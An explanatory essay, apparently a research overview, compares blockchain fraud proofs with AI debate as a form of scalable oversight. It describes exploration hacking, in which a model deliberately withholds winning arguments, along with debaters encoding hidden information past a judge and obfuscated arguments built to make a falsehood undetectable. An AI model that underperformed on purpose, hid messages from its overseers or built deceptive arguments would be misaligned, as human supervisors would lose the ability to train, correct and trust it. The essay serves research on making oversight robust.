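# Fraud proofs in blockchains and challenge-based oversight of AI: which assumptions carry over

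## What fraud proofs and AI debate have in common

A fraud proof is a procedure for proving to a blockchain that a result posted there is wrong. Optimistic rollups, which run transactions off a main blockchain such as Ethereum and post the results to it, depend on fraud proofs for their security because a posted result stands unless someone successfully challenges it. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue against each other, and a human or a weaker model decides which one wins. Both methods rely on a weak judge to rule on work it cannot redo, though rollup engineers want to protect money and AI safety researchers want to train honest models.

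Ethereum is a weak referee because its computing capacity is limited. Like other blockchains, it is a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement by each running every transaction. Nehab and Teixeira (2022) note in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* that adding computers therefore makes the network safer but doesn't let it execute more, because the capacity of a single reference machine limits the whole network.

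A person supervising an AI system has limited time and expertise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided.

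### A claim on a rollup, from posting to finality

Suppose Alice holds ether, Ethereum's currency, on the rollup Arbitrum One and wants to move it back to Ethereum. The rollup includes her withdrawal in a compressed batch of transactions that it posts to Ethereum. The batch fixes the transactions and their order, but Ethereum does not run them, so it has no record of the resulting balances.

A proposer supplies the missing result about once an hour, according to Arbitrum's documentation. The proposer posts a claim about the rollup's state as a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and backs it with a bond of 3,600 ether. The size of the bond reflects the cost of delay. Arbitrum One's bridge to Ethereum held about $3.4 billion in October 2024. At a return of 5% a year, delaying access to all of it for one extra week would have cost users about $3.27 million.

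A challenge period of about seven days follows, during which anyone can recompute the result from the posted transactions and compare it with the claim. The period is this long because an attacker might keep honest parties' messages off Ethereum, and a week is the usual conservative estimate of how long that could last. If nobody objects, the smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain) confirms the claim, Alice receives her ether, and the proposer may take back the bond. Olding explains in *Onchain Dispute Games* that it is safe to treat an unchallenged claim as true only if at least one observer would have refuted a false one.

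If the claim is false, a challenger posts the correct result as a rival claim. The two sides then repeatedly halve the disputed computation, a process called bisection, until they disagree about a single step. Ethereum executes that step itself, which is the one-step proof, and the side it refutes can make no further moves. Challengers must also post bonds of 555 and 79 ether at successive levels of detail, and may pool money for them. The losing side forfeits its stakes. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Arbitrum's present dispute protocol, allows the contract to give some of the forfeited money to the honest side to cover its costs. A dispute takes up to seven more days, so a last-moment challenge can delay Alice's withdrawal for fourteen days in all, along with every other pending withdrawal.

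Before BoLD, only parties on an approved list could post or challenge claims on Arbitrum One. Arbitrum opened both roles to everyone on 12 February 2025. Optimism, which develops another family of rollups, had announced its own open system in June 2024. Each move in a dispute on that system requires a bond, and a Security Council can override the outcome in an emergency (Optimism, 2024).

### A debate, from question to reward

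Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the basic game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge may be told, for example, to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side gains exactly what the other loses.

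*AI safety via debate* gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice, now one of the debaters, says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bali, or after the passport objection, would have missed a relevant fact. The debate should end when one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. A debate follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones, in the hope that strong opponents will pick the line that decides the answer.

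The developer has the systems play many such games against each other (self-play) and uses the verdicts to train them towards whatever wins. Human judges are too slow to decide every game, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict their verdicts. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep using the second model after training, and trust the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw. This resembles how a rollup accepts unchallenged results, although the parallel is an inference from the two designs.

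AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Their first test used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the right answer won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not. Rollups also make a party commit to its result before the dispute begins, so that it cannot change its claim in response to the challenge. The experiment provides little evidence about persuasion, however, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them.

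Large models have since been trained in a similar way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### Common ancestors

Both designs go back to refereed games, a model that Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes a game in which an efficient verifier exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power. One prover argues that the answer is yes, and the other argues that it is no. The verifier does not know which to believe, but may assume that the prover who is right follows the protocol.

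Feige and Kilian showed in 1997 that, with one round of messages, such a verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long the computation takes. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

Irving and colleagues prove a related result for debate, where both sides and the judge see every statement. With optimal play over polynomially many rounds, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. One of their examples is effectively a bisection. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some large number, and how many there are up to half of it. If she is lying about the total, she must be lying about one of the halves, and Bob says which. She then splits that half the same way, and the process repeats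 until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

Rollups inherited their version from cloud computing. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client with little computing power that delegates work to several servers and needs the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. *Specular* (2022), a paper on rollup design, summarises the protocol as one in which the client accepts at once if the servers agree and otherwise starts a bisection that takes a logarithmic number of rounds. The servers commit to their intermediate results with a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype, Quin, that worked on ordinary Windows programs. Their journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach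 its name and added a one-round protocol that extends techniques of Feige and Kilian.

Teutsch and Reitwießner brought the game to blockchains with Truebit, whose parties are a Solver, a Challenger and Judges. Its white paper, *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), first circulated in 2017. The rollup projects Arbitrum and Cartesi followed in 2018, the year of the debate proposal. In *Dave* (2024), Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira credit Canetti and colleagues with the fundamental idea behind optimistic rollups' fraud proofs. Alvarez and colleagues say that Arbitrum's original two-party game differed little from the 2011 protocol, apart from clocks for the players and an allowance for censorship.

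Debate theorists know the same sources. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite Feige and Kilian, and Li and colleagues cite both Feige and Kilian and the 2013 article. But rollup papers and debate papers seldom cite each other, and we can only infer what the experience of running rollups implies for debate.

### Who does what

| Role | Optimistic rollup | AI debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposer | Party that posts a result to the main chain | Model that gives and defends an answer |
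| Challenger | Anyone who recomputes the result and disputes it | Opposing model or critic |
| Referee | Smart contract on the main chain | Human judge or weaker model |
| Bond or reward | Deposit that the losing side forfeits | Training reward that one side wins at the other's expense |
| Evidence | Posted transactions, committed states and one executed step | The debaters' statements and whatever source material they reveal |
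| Finality | The challenge period runs out or the dispute ends, and withdrawals go through | The verdict enters training; in use, the answer stands unless the opponent points out a flaw |

Fraud proofs and AI debate differ most on bonds and finality. A bond makes cheating expensive for a party whose aims the rollup can't change, whereas a training reward is meant to change the model itself. A rollup may also go months without a dispute, while a model in debate training has one over every question.

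### What has to hold

The shared design works only under certain assumptions, some of which the two literatures state outright.

1. The parties can narrow any dispute to a step that the referee can check. On a rollup this may be one machine instruction. In a debate it is a single claim, and an obfuscated argument, with its error hidden among a great many plausible parts, may prevent the debaters from ever reaching the right one.
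2. The referee rules correctly. Alvarez and colleagues assume that the main chain eventually processes every transaction, and does so correctly. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, need human judgements that reward correct answers reliably enough.
3. The evidence is available. L2IV Research, the publication of an investor in rollup companies, lists public access to the data among the two basic requirements for fraud proofs. Irving and colleagues observe that a debate over a coin toss is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.
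4. At least one honest and capable challenger takes part. Alvarez and colleagues simply assume an honest party. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying out certain winning arguments so that training will not reinforce them.
5. Challenging pays. Arbitrum's documentation cites research which found that, without a reward for checking, validators have no stable strategy of always checking; in equilibrium their behaviour is partly random.
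6. Disputes end in time and at a bearable cost. In Base's *Proof System*, the operators of the rollup Base warn that a false result can become final if challengers cannot fund every dispute.
7. Errors can be reversed, or do limited harm. Optimism keeps a Guardian role, a global pause and delayed bond payouts as safeguards. Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes uses, where the most that one bad decision can cost, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

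### Exact rules and human judgement

A rollup's referee has an exact definition of the right answer. All sides agree on a starting state S₀ and a deterministic function F, and the correct state after step i is Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁). Every computer that applies F correctly reaches the same final state, so a claim of any other final state is false.

There is usually no such F for an AI's answer. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent carrying out a social science research project. The instructions are open-ended, many decisions have several plausible choices, and some requirements go unstated, such as not calculating statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then reporting the most surprising one. Theorists of debate fill the gap with an oracle, a black box that returns a human judgement on any question put to it. They then show mathematically how a judge can reach the right answer with few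 queries, where "right" means in agreement with the oracle. If people err systematically about some subject, a protocol can work perfectly and still reproduce their error.

Without a specification, AI debate also lacks an alternative that rollups have, which is to replace the challenger with a validity proof. This is a cryptographic proof, sent with the result, that the computation was done correctly. Nehab and colleagues wrote in 2024 that producing such a proof took many orders of magnitude more computation than running the program. Base has nonetheless designed Azul, a successor to its interactive system that combines validity proofs with attestations from secure hardware and shortens the wait from seven days to one when both support the same result.

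There are fewer proven ways to check work that only human judgement can define. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems on interactive proofs, in which a single prover convinces a weak verifier, fail once the computation may consult a black box, such as a human judge. Making two provers compete restores efficient checking. Li and colleagues cite newer single-prover methods that do work with a black box, but these need special structure, such as a result that still holds if a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong. So it seems a rollup can decide whether to rely on challengers largely by comparing costs, while an overseer of human-judged work will often have no general substitute for a competing prover.

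## Narrowing a disagreement to one checkable step

A competing prover helps a weak referee only if the two sides can narrow their disagreement to something the referee can check. Rollups do this by bisection, and AI debate uses its own protocols.

### Bisection between two parties

Both sides must describe the computation in the same way before they can search it for the step they dispute. The agreed starting state S₀ includes everything in the machine's memory and registers, and each application of the function F executes one instruction. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated computer because a smart contract can reproduce its instructions exactly. Each party applies F repeatedly on its own hardware until it reaches the final state Sₙ. If the parties report different final states, the game begins.

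A full state is too large to post on Ethereum, so the parties post hashes. Conway and colleagues arrange their machine's 4 gigabytes of memory as a Merkle tree. Each leaf holds 32 bytes, each hash above the leaves is computed from the two nodes below it, and the hash at the top, the root, represents the whole memory. A party can prove what one leaf contains by supplying the 27 hashes that link it to the root. Once a party has posted a root, it cannot later substitute a different state.

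In every round, the parties agree on the state at the start of a stretch of computation but disagree about the state at its end. The challenger posts the hash of the state at the midpoint. If the proposer accepts it, the dispute moves to the second half. If the proposer rejects it, the dispute moves to the first half. Either way, the next round covers half as much computation. A party that misses its deadline loses.

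Suppose a computation takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion. The proposer gets step 700 billion wrong, and all its later states are wrong as a result. The search then goes like this:

| Halving | State compared, after step | The parties' hashes | Steps still in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | match | 549,755,813,888 |
| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | differ | 274,877,906,944 |
| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | match | 137,438,953,472 |
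| 4 | 755,914,244,096 | differ | 68,719,476,736 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 699,999,999,999 | match | 1 |

Doubling the length of the computation would add only one more halving. Real disputes are of a similar size. According to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025), an honest party has to post at most about 60 transactions in a BoLD challenge. Arbitrum searches first for the disputed block, then for a big step within it, and then for a small step within that. Its *How BoLD bisection works* shows this with replayed disputes from a test network. Parties can also cut each stretch into more than two pieces. With sixteen, the trillion-step search takes ten rounds, but each round needs fifteen intermediate hashes instead of one.

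The dispute ends with a one-step proof. A party sends the contract the few pieces of memory that the disputed instruction touches, along with the hashes that tie them to the last agreed root. The contract checks those hashes, reads the instruction, executes it and computes the root of the resulting state. Whoever posted a different root loses. This check takes the same amount of work whether the computation had a thousand steps or a trillion. In tests of about 400,000 steps, *Specular* reports an average proof size of 558 bytes and a maximum of 3,684. Proofs that also had to include the disputed smart contract's code averaged 11.6 kilobytes.

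### Why the honest party wins

If two lists of states begin alike and end differently, they must diverge at some step. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, trace this observation to the 2013 article on refereed delegation. Bisection narrows the range while keeping its start agreed and its end disputed, so it can only stop at a step whose input the parties agree on and whose output they dispute. If the proposer's states stay wrong after its first error, as in the example, that step is the first error. If the proposer could instead make up states that leave the correct path, rejoin it and leave it again, the search might stop at a later divergence, which would work just as well.

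An honest party reruns the computation from S₀ and answers every question with the state it computed, so it doesn't need to know what its opponent did wrong. It never accepts a state that differs from its own, so the agreed input to the last step is correct, and executing F on that input gives the honest party's output. A liar can influence where the search ends, but no sequence of answers lets it win, and it loses on time if it stops responding.

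The argument assumes that an honest party defends the correct result. Coutinho (2024), in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, points out that the original game "doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars". Someone could post the correct result and then lose on purpose, so a player's defeat does not show that their result was false. Newer protocols fix this by making each party commit at the start to its whole sequence of states.

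### Doubly-efficient debate

The first protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse in their 2024 paper on debate is similar to bisection. One debater describes the middle state of a computation, the other picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until only one transition is left for the judge to check. The computation consists of an AI model following instructions in ordinary language, and some steps call for human judgement. The judge has to read the full claimed middle states, so its work grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

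A second protocol skips the halving. The proposer writes out its whole transcript, and the opponent names the step it considers wrong. The judge then reads only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. This would be impractical for a rollup proposer with a trillion steps, since the hashes alone would fill about 35 terabytes, so a rollup challenger has to request the intermediate states one at a time.

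Both protocols treat human judgement as fixed, so that a given question always gets the same answer. Li and colleagues model it this way too. But people disagree about whether a study is flawed or a clause is fair. The main protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treats each human answer as a random draw, as if the judge had picked a person from a crowd and asked them. It works as follows:

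1. At each step, the proposer states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is "yes", given the entries it depends on.
2. The two debaters choose a random number together. Each contributes a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. One honest contribution is enough to make the result random.
3. The proposer records "yes" if the random number is no greater than its stated probability, and "no" otherwise.
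4. The opponent may stop the debate at any step by objecting to the stated probability. The judge then puts that one question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with the proposer's figure. If the two are close enough the proposer wins, and otherwise the opponent does.
5. If the opponent never objects, the last entry in the transcript is the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. The model estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would find such a flaw in one of the studies, and leaves that study out. The opponent objects, and human raters look at that study alone. The model wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

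The protocol needs one further condition, because small errors can add up. If the proposer shifts every probability slightly in the same direction, a long computation may end with a very different answer even though no single step looks wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by requiring the computation to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. Averaging answers from a large population easily meets this condition, because a few wrong answers barely change the average. Computing whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not meet it, because changing a single answer flips the result.

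"Doubly-efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a limited amount of work. The original debate theorems allowed the honest side unlimited computation, so winning might have required it to search through every possible solution. In the new protocols, the honest side needs to do little more work than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The table compares the work required for a computation of T steps, where l is the length of a question to a human. The debate entries omit constant factors.

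| | Rollup bisection | Debate, fixed human answers | Debate, varying human answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest party's work | One run of T steps, plus hashing | T log T | K²T log T |
| Referee's work | About log₂ T rounds and one executed step | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Human judgements | None | A constant number | K² |

The number of judgements in the last column does not depend on T, provided K doesn't. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the savings in judgements disappear. Even with K equal to 1, the protocol's printed constants require about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question, enough to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked version of the theorem with different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. With either set of constants, the theorem describes how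 oversight scales but doesn't estimate how many judgements it would take in practice. A single debate is guaranteed to reach the right verdict with a probability of only three fifths, so the judge also has to repeat it and take the majority verdict.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge can decide any function computed by a circuit of s logic gates by reading log(s) + 3 bits of the debate. For 2⁴⁰ gates, that is 43 bits, close to the 40 halvings in the rollup example. The paper also shows that a judge who reads a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the input can decide everything that debate can efficiently decide. However, the theorem limits only how many bits the judge reads, and one of those bits might still be a hard question for a person.

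These results depend heavily on what the debaters can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that both models can predict human answers very accurately, and that the proposer can write out its reasoning in steps that a patient person could check. They concede that the first assumption may overestimate the models. A rollup challenger needs no comparable ability because it only has to run a program.

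The judge's tolerance for small errors also lets a debater convey information about something the judge never asked about. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can encode this information in slight changes to its stated probabilities and still win. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds, which reduces how much a debater can convey but makes more work for the judge. The verdict may be correct throughout, so a guarantee about verdicts doesn't cover everything the judge takes away from a debate.

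### Running a model as the disputed computation

Engineers have also applied fraud proofs directly to AI, by treating a model's arithmetic as the disputed computation. They want to let someone pay a stranger to run or train a model and be sure that the stranger did it. Ethereum cannot check the work by repeating it. According to Conway and colleagues, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices there would take over 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum meters computation. A block in early 2025 could hold 30 million gas, so this multiplication would have filled a hundred blocks.

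Plain bisection over machine instructions works poorly for large models. Both parties would have to run the whole model on the slow simulated computer, without the graphics processors (GPUs) that make AI practical. That computer also has only 4 gigabytes of memory, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, for example, takes up about 26. Conway and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. A neural network is a graph of operations such as matrix multiplications. In the first phase, the parties bisect over this graph, running it at full speed on ordinary hardware. Once they have isolated one operation, they translate only that one into machine instructions and bisect again. The simulated computer loads data as needed. A validity proof lets the contract check that the second search starts from the state on which the first ended.

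*Verde*, from the company Gensyn, covers training as well. A client gives two trainers the same model, data and settings. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly, and the trainers save checkpoints along the way. If their final models differ, the referee compares the hashes of the checkpoints and finds the first pair that do not match. The trainers rerun only the interval leading up to that checkpoint, with more closely spaced checkpoints, and the referee compares again, until they have isolated one training step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a trainer repeats less than 6% of the training but must store a few hundred gigabytes for a model of 8 billion parameters. With 100 checkpoints, the repeated share falls to about 1% and the storage rises to a few terabytes.

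The referee then looks for the first operation within that step on which the trainers differ. What it does next depends on the kind of difference:

- If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the agreed checkpoint or to an earlier operation whose output both accepted.
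- If they disagree only about the output, the referee has to run the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

Arun and colleagues estimate that a validity proof would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself. Hiring two trainers takes at least twice as much computation as the program, but less than ten times as much. The guarantee is weaker, though, because if both trainers cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result.

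Secure hardware can shorten the wait for an answer. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding et al., 2025) proposes running the model inside a protected area of a chip, which signs a statement that a particular program produced this answer to this question. The user can provisionally rely on the answer in under a second. Researchers have broken such protected areas before, so the design adds a challenge period, and the contract requires validity proofs for a random sample of fewer than 1% of cases. A challenger who gets a different answer bisects first over the model's layers and then over the matrix multiplications within one layer. Chan and colleagues work for DGrid AI, a company in this business, and their performance figures come from simulations.

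### When two honest machines disagree

All of this assumes that honest parties get identical results, but on GPUs they often don't. Computers store most numbers in AI models in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of addition can change the sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −100,000,000 and 1 first gives a total of 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel workers, and different chips split them differently. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but even a one-bit difference in the data produces a completely different hash. Exact bisection could therefore lead two honest parties to a step where the referee's result matches only one of theirs, and the other party would lose its bond.

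One remedy is to make the arithmetic exactly repeatable. Conway and colleagues use whole-number (fixed-point) arithmetic, which makes the model slightly less accurate, along with software that performs floating-point operations identically on every machine. Arun and colleagues still use a GPU but fix the order of its additions with a library called RepOps. This made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer on one large GPU and 374% longer on a smaller one. When they published RepOps, it worked only on single GPUs, but developers increasingly spread large models over many.

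In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) accept small differences instead. They ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation varied, and set the limits at three times the largest variation they saw. A challenger objects only if the proposer's output falls outside the limits, and the parties then search for the first group of operations where that happens. The search took 11 to 13 rounds for models with 1,000 to 5,000 operations. Over a whole dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as it takes to run the model once.

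Yao and colleagues offer two tests for the last operation. In the first, a program calculates the largest error that rounding could plausibly cause and rejects any output that differs by more than that. This limit is loose, and for language models it was 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the differences they measured. In the second, committee members rerun the operation and vote on whether the output lies within the measured limits.

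Yao and colleagues then attacked their own system by nudging many operations at once, trying to change the model's answer while keeping every nudge within the limits. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even after the team tripled those limits. Against the calculated limits, up to 2.4% succeeded on the language model Qwen3-8B. An older and still more cautious formula for the calculated limits let through as many as 58.6% of attacks on another model, BERT-large. Safety against a careful attacker thus came from the committee, so a system that began with a referee executing exact rules now also needs a vote with an honest majority.

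Doubly-efficient debate has the same difficulty with errors that are individually too small to punish. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address it by assuming that the computation is Lipschitz, whereas Yao and colleagues tested particular models and found that differences between chips did not build up from one operation to the next. Neither paper draws this comparison, but it suggests that anyone who lets a referee accept approximately correct steps needs some reason to believe that the final result will also be approximately correct.

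### A faithful run and a true answer

A fraud proof for an AI model settles whether a given model, with given parameters and a given input, produced a given output. It does not show whether the output is true or safe. If a model recommends a lethal dose of a drug when run exactly as specified, every honest challenger will get the same recommendation, and the result will stand. Training has the same limit. *Verde* can catch a trainer who adds poisoned data, because the client fixed the data in advance, but if the client's own data were poisoned, honest trainers would all produce the same compromised model.

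Judging only the answer has the opposite problem, because it doesn't establish which model produced it. Chan and colleagues criticise a scheme called Proof of Quality, in which small assessor models score each answer. A provider could charge for a model with 70 billion parameters but use one with 8 billion, as long as the answers scored well. They also expect providers to find nonsense that scores well. An overseer who cares about both the model and the answer would need one check that the intended model ran and another, such as debate, to judge its answer.

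### Comparing two models

Refereed learning uses competing provers to find out which of two models is more accurate. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) describes a researcher with two models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction can mean making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope, so the researcher wants to run as few experiments as possible. Two powerful provers offer help, and the researcher knows only that one of them is honest.

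To test the two models, the researcher needs a random sample of the proteins for which their predictions differ, and cannot trust either prover to pick it. If the predictions differ for only one protein in a billion, a random sample of all proteins, if it is of practical size, will probably include none of them.

Canetti and colleagues solve this with a halving game like the debate about counting primes, except that the provers count the inputs on which the two models disagree. The game ends at a single input that the researcher can check. For 40-bit inputs, there are about a trillion possibilities and the game takes 40 rounds, as in the rollup example. To draw a random case, the researcher picks a random position in the ordered list of disagreements, and a prover names the input at that position. The researcher then uses the same game to verify that the right number of disagreements come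 before it.

The provers also report what they say is the true answer for each sampled case. If their reports conflict, the researcher runs one experiment on one disputed case and from then on believes the prover who was right about it. With high probability, the researcher chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The researcher can make ε as small as they like, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε². One experiment is still enough. If some errors count more than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

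To achieve this precision, the provers generally need time exponential in the length of the input, because they may have to run both models on every possible input. Canetti and colleagues prove that, if certain standard problems are as hard as computer scientists believe, no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid such long running times, even if the provers can read the models' code. The provers can be efficient if the models depend on only a few known features of the input, or if the researcher will accept a small fixed margin of error on top of the ratio. The method also needs a ground truth that someone can look up or measure, as a laboratory can for proteins. If only human judgement can decide a question, the single experiment would be a single human verdict, and the choice of model could depend on whether that verdict was right.

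## False arguments whose error nobody can find

Bisection works because an honest party can tell whether any intermediate state is correct. A debater may not be able to do this, even when it knows that its opponent's conclusion is false. A dishonest opponent can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into so many plausible parts that neither side can find the wrong one efficiently. Buhl and colleagues say their safety case still needs, among other things, a debate protocol that avoids this problem.

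### Physics debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges knew less physics than the debaters. The team first recruited judges through an online platform, but many were inattentive or reasoned poorly. It then accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

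Dishonest debaters used several simpler tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. Some made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know what was said later. The debaters were people and couldn't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

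The team found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying. To construct one, the debater picks a sub-claim that supports the answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The sub-claim should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the false answer easy to defend.

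Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose that F is false and that A has an even chance of being true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, so one of them must be false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can then split each statement in the same way. Exactly one of the four new statements is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 statements, and checking one at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

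When nobody can find the error in a false argument, an honest opponent can only reply that each part is probably fine but that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a true argument. The two cases look much the same to the judge, because nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be correct. Honest arguments in the experiments were long too. Two that the team mapped had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a statement to favour the honest side.

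This is evidence that people can build such arguments, at least in physics. It is little help in estimating how often trained models would do so, since Barnes and Christiano describe examples rather than win rates. According to a reply under their post, the team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing where

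The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known algorithm finds them efficiently on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can claim that it has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But if it could reliably say which, it could keep narrowing the range until it had factored the number.

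Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to defeat debate, because the honest side could explain to the judge that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no similar giveaway in the physics arguments.

A rollup challenger can find the error because rerunning the computation gives it every intermediate state to compare. The rollup also fixes the computation in advance, so the proposer can't invent its own way of dividing up the problem. A challenger would be in the honest debater's position if it had learned the correct final balance from a reliable tip, without running the transactions. It would be sure that the posted result was wrong but couldn't tell whether the midpoint state was also wrong.

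*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a situation that may often arise with AI models, in which a model has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may answer a question quickly, while an argument that a person could check step by step might be as long as the whole training set. Doubly-efficient debate lets an honest opponent name the wrong step, but the proposer has to write out that entire argument. Recursive debate is meant to avoid this work by having the proposer state a few large sub-claims and expand only the one that the opponent disputes. The opponent then has to choose between sub-claims that it may be unable to evaluate, which makes obfuscation possible.

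The 2018 theory avoided the difficulty by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. In the debate about counting primes, Bob can name the wrong half because he can count the primes in both. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend the theory to NEXP, a larger class of problems where a correct answer may rest on an exponentially long argument, but they needed the same assumption. They concluded that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems for which a prover can write out one proof of manageable length and a verifier can check it using random choices. For these problems, the debaters might as well write out their arguments in full and let a model trained to imitate a human check them.

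One proposed remedy is to test whether the proposer can solve the kind of sub-problem it relies on. In the factoring example, the opponent multiplies two primes it chose and asks a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the product. The opponent already knows the factors, so it can expose a false answer. The test works only if the opponent can easily create problems together with their solutions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a counterexample familiar from blockchains, the proof-of-work puzzle, because it is hard to find even one such puzzle together with its solution.

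### Betting against the opponent's estimates

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the opponent to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed it in 2025, and a revised paper by a larger team, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrects a mistake in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem down and decides which part to examine next. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

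1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the claim into sub-claims, using an agreed rule for combining their answers.
3. Bob states how likely every combination of answers to the sub-claims is. His figures imply a new probability for the original claim.
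4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

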